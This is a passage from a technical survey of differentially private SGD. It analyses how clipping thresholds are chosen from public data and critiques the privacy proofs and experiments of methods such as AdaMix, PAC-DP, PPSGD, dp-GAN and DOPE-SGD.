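No percentile is right for every problem. In the earlier example of 800 gradients of length 0.5 and 200 of length 5 pointing the other way, the 90th percentile is 5. Clipping there gives a total error of 0.50, close to the minimum of 0.45 at C = 4. Clipping at the 75th percentile, which is 0.5, gives an average of +0.3 when the true average is −0.6. If the noise doubled, the best threshold would fall to 2.5, but the 90th percentile would still be 5. The best threshold depends on σ, the number of parameters and the directions of the gradients as well as their lengths, and a percentile takes only the lengths into account.

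*Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* analyses quantile clipping for losses with many local minima and gradients that are occasionally very long. In one of its examples, a fixed quantile leaves a clipping bias that never disappears. With a suitable quantile and schedule of step sizes, the version without privacy noise converges almost as fast as any method can.

### How far off a percentile from few records can be

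A small public set gives only an estimate of the population's 90th percentile. If the public records are independent draws from the private distribution, the only other assumption needed to calculate the size of the error is that no two gradients have exactly the same length.

Take n public records and set C to the kth smallest length. Let U be the share of the population with gradients shorter than C. For any single random record, the share of the population with shorter gradients is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Sorting the public lengths is therefore like sorting n uniform random numbers, and the kth smallest of these follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean and variance are

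k / (n + 1) and k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

| Public records | Threshold | Distribution of U | Mean | Standard deviation | Middle 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45th smallest | Beta(45, 6) | 88.2% | 4.5 points | 78% to 95% |
| 500 | 450th smallest | Beta(450, 51) | 89.8% | 1.3 points | 87% to 92% |

With 50 records, a trainer who aims for the 90th percentile may easily get the 80th or the 95th. The standard deviation of the percentile reached is roughly 30/√n percentage points for n records, so halving it takes four times as many records. With the 335 public images of MIT-67, it is about 1.6 points, small compared with the 15 points between the 75th and 90th percentiles.

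How much this changes C depends on how the lengths are distributed. If they follow an exponential distribution, with many short gradients and a few much longer ones, the standard deviation of C is 18% of its average with 50 records and 6% with 500. An error of this size is usually tolerable. In the earlier example, raising C from 4 to 5 increased the total error by only about a tenth.

The error is much larger if the percentile falls in a gap between two groups. Suppose that 10% of all gradients have length 5 and the rest have lengths close to 0.5. If C is the 45th smallest length among 50 public records, it is 5 when the sample contains at least six long gradients, which has a probability of 38%, and about 0.5 otherwise. Using 500 records does not help, because the two outcomes are then nearly equally likely. The trainer would have to choose a percentile further from the gap.

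Sampling error also lasts longer than privacy noise, because AdaMix draws new noise at every step but measures gradient lengths on the same public images. If the sample contains too few hard images, the threshold C_t can stay too low for the whole run.

### Public images that the model has already learned

The calculation above assumes that the model treats public and private records alike. That assumption fails in AdaMix because the warm start trains the classifier on the public images, and every later update includes their gradients without noise.

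The MIT-67 results give an idea of the difference. After training on the public images alone, the classifier gets 43.58% of the test images wrong. It hasn't seen the private images yet either, so it should get a similar share of them wrong. When it gets an image wrong, it gives the correct class a probability of at most 0.5, so with features of length 1, the image's gradient has a length of at least 0.5. About 44% of the private gradients should therefore be at least that long when private training begins.

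The gradients on the public images may be much shorter than those on the private images. A linear classifier with 2,048 features can normally fit 335 images without error, and the longer the warm start continues, the closer the gradients on those images get to zero. The 90th percentile of the public lengths could then be below the median of the private ones. More public images of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but would not remove this gap as long as the model could fit them all.

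A lower threshold leads to more clipping, less noise and less weight for the private images relative to the public ones. AdaMix still made good use of the private images at ε = 3. On CUB-200 and Caltech-256, an even lower percentile worked better, so too low a threshold was probably not the main problem there. However, setting the threshold at the 90th percentile of public gradient lengths, as AdaMix does, does not necessarily leave about 90% of private gradients unclipped.

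Keeping some public images out of the warm start and measuring C_t only on those would solve this problem. With only two or five images per class, though, this would reduce accuracy considerably, because the warm start contributes more to accuracy than the clipping rule does.

### A single measurement before training

Gupta and Viswanadha (2026), in *MOMENT-DP*, studied noise that is correlated from one step to the next and used public data to choose a reasonable threshold C for a small image network. They set aside 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, as public calibration data and trained on 40,000 others. They set C to the median gradient length on 200 of the calibration images and kept it fixed.

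The median of 200 records is accurate to about 3.5 percentage points, and the network never trains on the calibration images. But the experiment gives little evidence about whether the median was a good choice, because Gupta and Viswanadha did not compare thresholds and the network was only 12% to 23% accurate after 100 steps.

*Differential Privacy as a Perk* (2025), on federated learning over radio channels, calls it common to measure gradient lengths once, during a short warm-up or validation run, and set the threshold at a suitable percentile. Unless that run uses public records, the threshold also needs privacy protection.

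### Searching for the threshold on public data

With enough public data, a trainer can skip the percentile and test directly which threshold gives the most accurate model. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Understanding adaptive gradient clipping in DP-SGD, empirically*. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, describe the method as a greedy search for the best threshold on public data, combined with a function that lowers the threshold during training. A greedy search moves to whichever nearby value gives an immediate improvement. Unlike a percentile, the search accounts for the noise, but the threshold decays according to a formula instead of the gradients.

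*PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to federated learning in which each participant, or client, chooses its own privacy budget ε and adds its own noise. Before training, the server simulates private training on a public or synthetic dataset over a grid of privacy budgets and thresholds. It records the threshold that gave the highest accuracy for each ε and fits a quadratic curve F(ε) to these thresholds. During training, each client follows a schedule that does not depend on any client's data, clipping at F(ε) for the first 60% of the rounds and then lowering its threshold smoothly to about a tenth of that value.

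Zhou and colleagues argue that percentile rules depend on a percentile and a starting threshold that someone has to guess, and that good guesses for a simple task can fail on a harder one. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, their method reached 94.3% accuracy, while two methods that track a quantile of the observed gradient lengths reached 58.1% and 49.7%. Neither of those two used public data, so the experiment does not compare a search on public data with a percentile of public gradient lengths.

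A well-chosen constant C sometimes did nearly as well as PAC-DP. On CIFAR-10, a fixed C = 5 reached 30% accuracy in as few rounds, although on MNIST it ended 18.2% lower. Part of the decay's benefit may be unrelated to clipping, because lowering an already low C acts like lowering the learning rate, which often improves the end of a training run. Testing a fixed C with a decaying learning rate would show how much of the gain comes from this.

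The fitted curves also show how much the result depends on the public dataset:

- MNIST: C = −5.52ε² + 12.07ε + 1.40
- CIFAR-10: C = 0.04ε² + 1.29ε + 1.11

At ε = 1, the first curve gives C = 7.9 and the second gives C = 2.4. A threshold from one curve would therefore be wrong by a factor of about three for the other task, although Zhou and colleagues say that the method works even when the public dataset differs considerably from the clients' data. They also suggest using the curves for budgets outside the simulated range, but the MNIST curve peaks near ε = 1.1 and becomes negative above ε = 2.3, where it gives no usable threshold.

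Both curves give smaller thresholds for stricter privacy over most of the range that Zhou and colleagues tested. Rehn and colleagues found the opposite when fine-tuning pretrained models. One possible reason is that PAC-DP's search varies C but not the learning rate. Strong noise requires smaller steps, and with a fixed learning rate, the only way to get them is to reduce C.

Searching for a threshold takes far more computation and public data than computing a percentile. Testing ten thresholds at each of ten privacy budgets requires 100 simulated training runs and enough public records to train and test a model in each. Computing a percentile requires one extra pass over a few hundred public records per training step.

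The reported gains also need confirmation on other tasks. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated the experiments behind 11 recent techniques for private image classification and got results consistent with the originals for all 11. When they changed the dataset or the model, only seven techniques fully delivered the claimed improvements. Common weaknesses among the others were missing ablations, too few test tasks and results from a single run, which can be misleading because privacy noise makes accuracy vary between runs.

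## What the privacy and accuracy guarantees cover

Taking the clipping threshold from public records uses no privacy budget. The proof is short, but it holds only under certain conditions and is not sufficient for either PPSGD or dp-GAN. The accuracy guarantees are weaker, and no convergence theorem for these methods shows that a threshold from public data beats a well-chosen fixed one.

### Why the threshold costs nothing

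The argument is simplest for AdaMix, which uses every private record in every step. We assume an attacker knows the public records and sees the model's weights after each step. We consider step t for two neighbouring private datasets, D and D′.

1. Fix the public records and the weights from the earlier steps. The trainer computes C_t from these alone, so C_t is the same number for D and D′.
2. After clipping, the sums of the gradients on D and D′ differ by a vector of length at most C_t.
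3. The trainer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC_t to each entry. The two sums are therefore at most 1/σ standard deviations apart, whatever C_t is.
4. Everything that follows, including the weight update and the calculation of C_{t+1}, uses only the noisy sum and public information, so it adds no privacy loss.

The weights depend on the private records, so D and D′ will usually lead to different thresholds later in the run. This does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the composition theorem for Gaussian noise only requires each step to be private for every possible value of the earlier outputs.

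Golatkar and colleagues add up the steps with Gaussian differential privacy, which describes the privacy loss by one number, μ. An attacker who tries to tell D from D′ does no better than someone who sees a single random number and has to guess whether its distribution has mean 0 or mean μ, with standard deviation 1 in both cases. One step has μ = 1/σ, and the squares of the μ's add up, so T steps have

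μ = √(T/σ²) = √T/σ.

With T = 100 and σ = 20, μ is 0.5. The conversion to the usual parameters is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For μ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε just under 2. If neighbours differ by replacing a record, as in PPSGD, the sums can differ by 2C_t, so μ doubles to 1 and ε rises to about 4.4.

Golatkar and colleagues' main text gives ρ = T²/(2σ²) and μ = √(2ρ), which would make μ = T/σ. In the example, μ would be 5 and ε about 33. The T² is almost certainly a misprint for T. One proposition in their appendix repeats it, but the composition lemma behind that proposition, a later corollary and the theoretical version of the algorithm all give T. The misprint need not have affected their experiments, because they calculated the number of steps with a software library.

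C_t does not appear in the formula for μ, so the privacy guarantee holds for any fixed public dataset, however unrepresentative. In the extreme case where every public gradient is zero, C_t is also zero. Clipping then sets every private gradient to zero, so the step is perfectly private but makes no use of the private data.

The proof fails at the first step if the trainer measures the threshold on the private records. Suppose C_t is the length of the longest private gradient. If that length is 1 on D, and D′ adds one record whose gradient has length 100, the noise is a hundred times larger on D′. An attacker who sees thousands of entries could tell the two datasets apart from the size of the noise alone.

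### The loss of an individual record

The guarantee is a worst case, and the threshold does affect how much privacy a particular record loses. Golatkar and colleagues calculated this loss for each private image. Leaving out the projection, a record whose gradient has length g_t at step t has

μ = √(Σ min(g_t, C_t)² / (σ²C_t²)).

If a record's gradient is half as long as the threshold at every step, its μ is half the worst case. In the example above, its μ would be 0.25 instead of 0.5, and its ε about 0.9 instead of 2. These individual values depend on the private data, so publishing them would leak information.

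With AdaMix at ε = 3, most images had nearly the same privacy loss, close to the maximum. Golatkar and colleagues take this as a sign that the method uses the privacy budget efficiently. It also implies that most private gradients were near or above the clipping threshold C_t for most of the run, because a record reaches the maximum only if its gradient is at least as long as C_t at every step. If 90% of the private gradients had been well below the threshold, most images would have had noticeably lower privacy loss. This supports the earlier calculation that, after the warm start, the 90th percentile of the public gradient lengths is a low percentile of the private ones.

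### Budgets that depend on earlier outputs

The calculation of μ also assumes that the trainer fixes σ and the number of steps in advance. PPSGD instead gives the next step a larger budget whenever the noise is large compared with the public gradient at the current model. Earlier noisy steps produced that model, so both the budgets and the number of steps depend on the private records.

Wang and Zhou prove that PPSGD is private by combining a composition theorem with the fact that training stops before the sum of the step budgets exceeds the total. However, they state the theorem for budgets fixed in advance. In *Privacy Odometers and Filters*, Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) pointed out that such theorems do not automatically cover budgets chosen during the computation. They defined a privacy filter as a rule that stops a computation before it exceeds a preset budget, and PPSGD's stopping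 condition is such a rule.

According to *DDUO* (2021), which describes a tool for checking the privacy of programs, a filter lets budgets be chosen adaptively with the same guarantee as budgets fixed in advance if the ε's and δ's simply add. Under advanced composition, in which the total grows more slowly because random losses partly average out, the filters of Rogers and colleagues have slightly worse constants than fixed budgets would. The filters in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) essentially match advanced composition, and the paper cites other filters for Gaussian differential privacy. A version of AdaMix that varied σ during training could use one of those.

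The filter does not weaken PPSGD's privacy guarantee. PPSGD gives step t a budget ρ_t in a form of DP that limits averages of powers of a likelihood ratio. Let r_t be the probability (density) of the step's output under D divided by that under D′, given the earlier outputs. For each power α in the permitted range, the guarantee for one step limits the average of r_t^α under D′ to at most e^{α(α−1)ρ_t}. The earlier outputs determine ρ_t before the step begins, so r_t^α divided by this limit has an average of at most 1, whatever those outputs were. The product of these quotients over the whole run therefore also has an average of at most 1. Since the budgets never add up to more than ρ_total in any run, the average of (r₁r₂⋯r_T)^α is at most e^{α(α−1)ρ_total}, the same limit as for budgets fixed in advance.

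PPSGD computes each step on a random batch, and the batch's privacy budget still needs checking during training. The theorem that converts this budget into one for the whole dataset requires it to be at most 0.1, among other conditions. A batch budget that starts at 0.01 and grows by 30% at a time exceeds that limit after nine increases. The published algorithm refers to the conditions in a footnote but has no step that enforces them.

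### Clipping one gradient in several groups

The proof for dp-GAN contains a more serious error. dp-GAN splits each gradient into k pieces, clips piece j to its own bound c_j and adds noise with standard deviation σc_j. Zhang and colleagues argue that the pieces share no entries, so by parallel composition, releasing all of them uses no more privacy budget than releasing one.

Parallel composition is a theorem about disjoint sets of records. If one computation uses only the records of patients in Leeds and another only those in York, each patient affects one result, and the combined privacy loss is at most the larger of the two individual losses. The theorem does not apply to a gradient split into k pieces, because the same record affects all of them.

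To find the correct cost, divide piece j by c_j. The noise in every entry then has standard deviation σ, and one record contributes k pieces of length at most 1. Placed end to end, they form a vector of length at most

√(1² + 1² + … + 1²) = √k.

The sensitivity is therefore √k instead of 1, so the effective noise multiplier is σ/√k. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used k = 5 and σ = 1.086, which gives an effective multiplier of 0.49. On one of their larger datasets, with k = 7 and σ = 0.434, it is 0.16.

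A privacy accountant, the routine that tracks the total loss during training, could have corrected for this. In dp-GAN it receives k along with σ and the batch size, but the paper never explains what it does with k. Even the natural correction, counting each update as k separate steps, would not be enough, because all k pieces come from the same random batch. For a record that enters the batch with a small probability q, the average squared likelihood ratio of one update exceeds 1 by

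q²(e^{s²/σ²} − 1),

where s is the sensitivity. At σ = 1.086, this is 1.3q² for a single threshold and 68q² for five groups. Five separately sampled steps would add up to only about 6.7q², a tenth of the correct figure.

The pseudocode in the paper happens to add enough noise to make up for the error. It draws fresh noise for each of the 64 images in a batch, so the noise in the sum is eight times σc_j, more than the factor of √5 (about 2.2) needed. Schwabedal and colleagues found that the noise in the released code was eight times too small, so the code lacks this protection.

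Correct group clipping multiplies the noise by √k, which reduces the benefit of grouping. In the earlier example with bounds of 5 and 0.5, the noise rises to 7.1 for the two large parameters and 0.71 for the two small ones. A single threshold would give all four noise of about 5, so grouping still greatly reduces the noise on the small parameters but increases it on the large ones.

### Records and choices outside the guarantee

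The privacy guarantee does not protect the people in the public dataset. If the clipping threshold is set at a percentile of the public gradient lengths, it can equal the exact gradient length of one public record. The guarantee also does not cover what the public records reveal about people in the private dataset, for example when a patient's file is public and a relative's file is private.

"Any fixed public dataset" also means the choice of public records must not depend on the private ones. If a hospital searches an open image collection for the pictures most similar to its own scans, the selection leaks information about the scans before training begins.

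Experiments often create public data by moving records out of the private set, as Zhang and colleagues did with 2% of MNIST. With real people's data, this would remove protection from everyone whose record was moved. Choosing the records at random and keeping the choice secret would not help much, because each person would still face a 2% chance of full exposure. The δ for the original dataset could therefore be as high as 0.02, which is 2,000 times the usual 10⁻⁵.

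The privacy loss from tuning also remains. Golatkar and colleagues tried at least three learning rates for each ε and reported the best result. If three runs each used the private records at ε = 3, their combined μ would be √3 times that of one run, which corresponds to an ε of about 5.7. Comparing the finished models on public records would not reduce this, because the privacy loss comes from training them.

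### What AdaMix's convergence theorem covers

Golatkar and colleagues prove that public data can make private training more accurate, but the proof concerns the warm start and not the threshold. Suppose that training starts from weights w_ref, that the best weights are w\*, that no gradient is longer than L and that there are N records in total. After enough steps, the privacy noise raises the expected training loss by at most

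√d · L · ‖w\* − w_ref‖ / (N · μ).

The error that privacy adds is proportional to the distance between the starting point and the optimum, so a better starting point reduces it. A single pass over N_pub public records gets within a distance of the optimum proportional to 1/√N_pub, so using four times as many public records halves this error.

The theorem applies to a simplified algorithm that neither clips nor projects gradients and scales its noise to L. It also assumes the public and private records come from the same distribution and the expected loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction.

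Golatkar and colleagues defend the omission of clipping by citing a known result for generalised linear models, such as AdaMix's classifier. For these models, clipping at a fixed threshold C is equivalent to training on a modified loss that grows more slowly for large errors, and training converges to the minimum of that loss. The modified loss changes if the threshold changes at every step, and Golatkar and colleagues call their adaptive rule a heuristic.

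### How quantile clipping biases training

*On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (Shulgin and Richtárik, 2024) gave the first comprehensive convergence analysis of quantile clipping. Shulgin's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning*, revises this analysis and improves the convergence rates. Both versions allow losses with many local minima, so they measure convergence by how small the true gradient becomes.

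Let h be the share of gradients longer than the threshold (0.1 if the threshold is the 90th percentile), and let V be the variance of the per-example gradients, summed over all parameters. If V is finite, the average clipped gradient lies within √(V·h) of a shortened copy of the true gradient, and the threshold exceeds the length of the true gradient by at most √(V/h).

| Percentile | h | Limit on the bias | Limit on the threshold when the true gradient is zero |
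|---|---|---|---|
| 75th | 0.25 | 0.50√V | 2.0√V |
| 90th | 0.10 | 0.32√V | 3.2√V |
| 99th | 0.01 | 0.10√V | 10√V |

Without privacy noise, the resulting bound on the average squared gradient length for T steps of size γ has three terms, proportional to 1/(γT), γV and hV. Taking more and smaller steps shrinks the first two, but the third remains as long as the percentile is fixed.

The thesis gives a family of examples in which this bias actually occurs, so it is not just a weakness of the proof. In one example, the model is a single number x. The loss is x²/2 on 90% of the records and (x + 10)²/2 on the other 10%, so the gradients are x and x + 10, and the average loss is lowest at x = −1. At that point, 90% of the gradients are −1 and 10% are +9, which average to zero. But the clipping threshold is the 90th percentile of the gradients' lengths, which is 1, so clipping cuts the +9 to +1.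 The clipped average is −0.8, which moves the model away from the optimum and towards x = 0. At x = 0 the threshold is zero, so training stops even though the true gradient is 1.

Raising the percentile during training removes the bias in theory. In the thesis, when V is finite, h and the step size both shrink like 1/√t, so the percentile might rise from the 90th at step 100 to the 99th at step 10,000. The average squared gradient length then falls roughly like 1/√T, the standard rate for SGD. Shulgin and Richtárik originally obtained only the slower rate T^(−1/3).

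Privacy noise works against such a schedule. It adds a term to the bound proportional to γV · dσ²/(B²h), which becomes ten times larger between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Minimising the sum of this term and the bias term gives a best h proportional to

√γ · σ√d / B.

More clipping is therefore needed when the noise is stronger, the model has more parameters or the batches are smaller. Because these are upper limits, the formula shows which way to adjust clipping, but not which percentile to use. Training for more steps does not solve the problem, because σ must grow with √T to stay within a fixed privacy budget.

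The analysis also assumes that the trainer knows the exact percentile of the private gradient lengths. Public records give only an estimate, but the limit on the bias still holds if it is calculated from the share of private gradients that the threshold actually clips. For 50 in-distribution records, the range calculated earlier was the 78th to the 95th percentile, which gives a limit between 0.47√V and 0.22√V. The limit is higher still if the model has already learned the public records, as in AdaMix.

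Fixed thresholds have a similar problem. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) shows that the squared gradient length under DP-SGD has a bias term of min(V, V²/C²), and its matching lower bounds show that no better analysis could remove this term. *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD*, by Khah, Chezhegov and colleagues, extends the theory for fixed thresholds to gradients that are occasionally extremely long. It too proves convergence only to a region around the optimum, and the trainer can balance the size of that region against the privacy noise. None of these results shows that a threshold set from public data is better than a good fixed one.

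### The most that public data can add

Other theoretical work examines how much any algorithm could gain from public data, regardless of how it uses the data. *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an algorithm semi-DP if it satisfies DP for the private records only. The paper compares the best possible semi-DP algorithm with the simple strategies of discarding the private records or treating every record as private.

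For convex losses and in-distribution public data, the expected loss on new records exceeds its minimum in the worst case by about

min{ 1/√n_pub, 1/√n + √d/(nε) },

where n_pub is the number of public records and n is the total. This leaves out a scale factor, constants and logarithms. The first term is the error from using only the public records, and the second is the error from treating all records as private. In the worst case, no algorithm improves on the better of the two strategies by more than a constant or logarithmic factor.

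The proof applies only to small ε and to algorithms that treat all coordinates alike. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* reaches the same conclusion for ε up to 1, without the restriction on algorithms. Its hardest cases include generalised linear models, so using a model as simple as AdaMix's classifier does not avoid the limit.

How the strategies compare depends heavily on the number of parameters. The table applies the formula to 100,000 total records and ε = 1.

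| Parameters d | Error with all records private | Public records that match it alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0042 | 57,700 |
| 1 million | 0.013 | 5,770 |
| 100 million | 0.103 | 94 |

For a model with 100 million parameters, fewer than a hundred public records give as low a worst-case error as 100,000 private records. This agrees with AdaMix's experiments, in which training on a few public images per class often gave better results than fully private training.

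AdaMix's theorem proves an advantage over fully private training, but not over the better of fully private and public-only training. For strongly convex losses, the error of public-only training is proportional to 1/N_pub, and privacy adds about d/(N²μ²) to the error of fully private training. In AdaMix's theorem, the error that privacy adds is proportional to √d/(N · √N_pub · μ), which is the geometric mean of these two quantities. It falls with every additional public record, but a geometric mean is never below the smaller of its two parts.

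Constant factors can still matter in practice. To estimate an average, Lowy and colleagues give private and public records different weights and add only as much noise as the private weight requires. When using only public data is the better of the two simple strategies, weighting reduces the squared error by up to about half compared with that strategy. In an example with 10,000 records, 80 of them public, the error is 1.98 times smaller. Compared with the simple strategies, the same weighting inside SGD reduced test error on CIFAR-10 by 8% to 9% for a linear classifier and by up to 18.9% for a deep network. AdaMix has no separate weight for this balance, which depends instead on C_t.

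The limit for new records depends on the public data being in-distribution. If they may be arbitrary and the aim is to minimise the loss on the training records themselves, public data help even less. With δ = 0, Lowy and colleagues show that the worst-case error is then proportional to

min{ n_priv/n, d/(nε) },

where n_priv is the number of private records. For 10,000 records, 1,000 parameters and ε = 1, public data improve on this beyond constant factors only if more than about 9,000 of the records are public.

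Unlabelled public data are an exception to these pessimistic results. For generalised linear models, *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* uses them to find a smaller space in which to train, which neither simple strategy does. With roughly n_priv · ε unlabelled public records, the error no longer depends on the number of parameters.

These limits have little bearing on the choice of clipping threshold. They apply to losses whose gradients never exceed a known length L, so a trainer can set C = L without any data and clip nothing. In the worst case, the gradients are about that long. If L is 100 but almost every gradient has length 1, a trainer who learns this from a public sample can lower C to 1 and cut the noise a hundredfold, and the bounds do not rule out a correspondingly large gain in accuracy.

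For AdaMix's classifier, the known limit is only 1.41, so a better threshold can help less. When all the layers of a deep network are trainable, there is usually no useful limit. The closest theoretical parallel is estimating an average when the range of the data is unknown. *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization* notes that earlier work had proved that a small amount of public data helps with that problem.

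## Using public data to change what is clipped

The methods described so far use public gradients mainly to estimate how long the private ones are. Public gradients also show which way the private gradients tend to point and which parameters they affect most. A trainer can use this information to transform the private gradients before clipping them, so that a smaller threshold does less harm.

### DOPE-SGD: clipping around the public gradient

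In *Effectively Using Public Data in Privacy Preserving Machine Learning*, Nasr, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) clip the difference between each private gradient and the public gradient. Each step of their method, DOPE-SGD, works as follows.

1. Draw a random batch of public records and compute their average gradient ĝ at the current model.
2. Draw a private batch, compute the per-example gradients and subtract ĝ from each.
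3. Clip each difference to length C and add ĝ back.
4. Sum the results, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each entry and update the model.

A private gradient g therefore becomes

ĝ + (g − ĝ) / max(1, ‖g − ĝ‖/C).

Suppose the model has two parameters and ĝ = (4, 3), which has length 5. Two private records have gradients (4.6, 2.2) and (3.2, 3.6), with lengths 5.1 and 4.8. Ordinary clipping needs C = 5 to leave them almost unchanged. Their differences from ĝ are (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), both of length 1, so DOPE-SGD can use C = 1 without changing either gradient. At the same σ, this cuts the noise to a fifth. Ordinary clipping at C = 1 would cut the noise just as much, but would also shrink the gradients to about a fifth of their length.

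If no private gradient differs from the public gradient ĝ by more than C, ĝ cancels out and the sum is exactly that of the private gradients. Otherwise, clipping pulls the update towards ĝ. For example, if ĝ is (4, 3), a private gradient of (−2, −5) differs from it by (−6, −8), which has length 10. Clipping this difference to C = 1 and adding ĝ back gives (3.4, 2.2), so a record whose gradient points almost opposite to ĝ contributes a vector in nearly the same direction as ĝ.

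The public gradient also keeps its full length however small C is. Lowy and colleagues, whose method mixes public gradients with noisy private ones, found that the longer gradient can dominate the update if the two differ greatly in length. They got better models by rescaling every public gradient to length C.

### How close the gradients have to be

Nasr and colleagues consider losses for which no gradient is longer than L and, at every model, the gradients of all possible records lie within distance r of some point. They prove that if the trainer knows that point and clips around it at r, training has the same distribution of outcomes as ordinary DP-SGD clipped at L with equally large noise, because neither method clips anything. The sensitivity, however, falls from L to r, and the bound on ε falls in the same proportion. In the example, L is about 5 and r is 1, so the bound is about five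 times smaller.

They warn that this assumption may not hold in deep learning, and it can fail even for simple models. In a two-class logistic classifier whose weights are all zero, two records with the same features x and opposite labels have gradients x/2 and −x/2. No point is closer to both gradients than zero is, so changing the origin cannot help with this pair.

In practice, most gradients need to be close to ĝ, but not all. The decomposition used earlier for PPSGD shows when this is likely. With μ as the true mean gradient and V as the total variance of the per-example gradients, the average squared length of a private gradient is ‖μ‖² + V. Its average squared distance from the mean of n independent public gradients is V + V/n. Subtracting ĝ therefore shortens the vectors on average only if

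‖μ‖² > V/n.

| ‖μ‖² | V | Public records n | Typical length | Typical distance from ĝ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 100 | 5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 24 | 100 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 24 | 10 | 5 | 5.1 |

The first row resembles early training, when most records' gradients point in similar directions. The other two resemble late training, when the mean gradient is short and the records' gradients point in different directions. Moving the origin then barely shortens the vectors, and with few public records it lengthens them. This fits a measurement by Nasr and colleagues, who compared noisy updates with the true gradient of the same batch. DOPE-SGD's updates matched the true gradient more closely than DP-SGD's did, especially in the early iterations.

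### A gap in the privacy proof

The sum that DOPE-SGD releases, before noise, is

|B_t| · ĝ + Σ clip(g − ĝ),

where |B_t| is the number of private records in the batch. Nasr and colleagues argue that ĝ comes from public data, so only the second term matters and the sensitivity is C. But if neighbours differ by adding a record and every record enters the batch at random, as in standard DP-SGD, |B_t| depends on the private data too. A record that enters the batch adds its own copy of ĝ as well as its clipped difference, so the sum can change by up to ‖ĝ‖ + C. In the example this is 6 instead of 1, and the effective noise multiplier is σ/6.

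If the batch size is fixed and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record, the copies of ĝ cancel and the sensitivity is 2C. *Statistical Inference for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2025) also gives 2C, the usual value for replacement. The stated sensitivity of C is therefore too low under either definition of neighbouring datasets.

The method is easy to repair. The trainer can sum only the clipped differences, add the noise, divide by the expected batch size B and then add ĝ once. Adding or removing a record then changes the private sum by at most C, and adding ĝ afterwards loses no privacy. The repair should hardly affect accuracy. For B = 4,096, the largest that Nasr and colleagues tried, the actual batch size typically varies by only about 60 records, or 1.5%.

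### How much the origin contributes

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵, DOPE-SGD reached 75.1% accuracy with 2,000 public images, compared with 68.1% for what Nasr and colleagues call the previous state of the art. They took the public images at random from the training set, so these were in-distribution. They also trained a diffusion model on them and used it to generate 40,000 more images. Their ablation adds one technique at a time:

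| Training method | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD without public data | 64.9% | |
| + warm start on the public images | 68.1% | 3.2 |
| + warm start on the generated images | 72.0% | 3.9 |
| + generated images in the training batches | 73.7% | 1.7 |
| + clipping around the public gradient | 74.8% | 1.1 |
| + combining the last models of the run | 75.1% | 0.3 |

The new origin accounts for 1.1 of the 7 points gained over the earlier best, and the generated images account for 5.6. Adding them to the batches helps partly because it nearly halves each private record's chance of entering a batch, which allows less noise at the same ε. The final step averages the parameters of recent models or combines their predictions by vote. It uses no extra privacy budget because the privacy analysis already covers every intermediate model.

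A model trained only on the augmented public data reached 69.4%, higher than the earlier private method's 68.1%. Training on the private images as well added 5.7 points.

The origin made more difference in some of the other experiments. These are the results at ε = 2 when both methods had the same public data. Purchase10 is a set of shopping records with ten classes of customer.

| Task | Use of public data by both methods | DP-SGD | DOPE-SGD |
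|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | Warm start | 64.2% | 70.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small network | Warm start and batches | 68.0% | 73.0% |
| Purchase10 | Warm start | 35.7% | 37.4% |
| Purchase10 | Warm start and batches | 39.2% | 45.6% |

Without a warm start, the small network reached 70.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with DOPE-SGD, compared with 50.1% with DP-SGD. This gap is weak evidence about clipping, because DOPE-SGD used a public gradient at every step and DP-SGD had no public data. A federated experiment with handwritten characters is more informative, because both methods used data from the 2% of users who were unprotected. Without a warm start, DOPE-SGD was 0.5 to 1.6 points better than a version of DP-SGD that exempted those users from privacy protection.

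A warm start may weaken the method because it leaves the average public gradient close to zero, and clipping around such a point is almost the same as ordinary clipping. Nasr and colleagues note that many public images had zero loss after the warm start. With the small network, DOPE-SGD did better without a warm start at three of the four privacy budgets, and at ε = 1 the difference was 4.5 points. Fresh generated images should reduce this problem because the model has not memorised them.

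Generating good images requires enough real ones. Image quality improved sharply as the number of public images rose from 500 to 2,000, and at ε = 2 the full method reached 68.9% with 500, 73.5% with 1,000 and 75.1% with 2,000. The generated images also take a long time to produce. Training the diffusion model took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, and generating 40,000 images took about a week.

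DOPE-SGD also improved GPT-2, a pretrained language model, when Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text with 4% of the training text public. At ε = 1, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 21.23 to 19.09, compared with 15.40 without privacy. At ε = 0.25, it was 19.16. Since quadrupling the privacy budget lowered perplexity by only 0.07, much of the improvement probably came from the public text.

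All these figures exclude the privacy loss from tuning. Nasr and colleagues report the best result from a search grid of 3,360 combinations of settings. The grid only includes clipping thresholds C from 0.5 to 1.5, so the new origin cannot have allowed more than a threefold reduction in C.

### AdaDPS: rescaling before clipping

dp-GAN clipped groups of parameters separately, so that those with small gradients received less noise. Li, Zaheer and colleagues (2022), in *Private Adaptive Optimization with Side Information*, rescale the parameters instead, so that one threshold suits them all.

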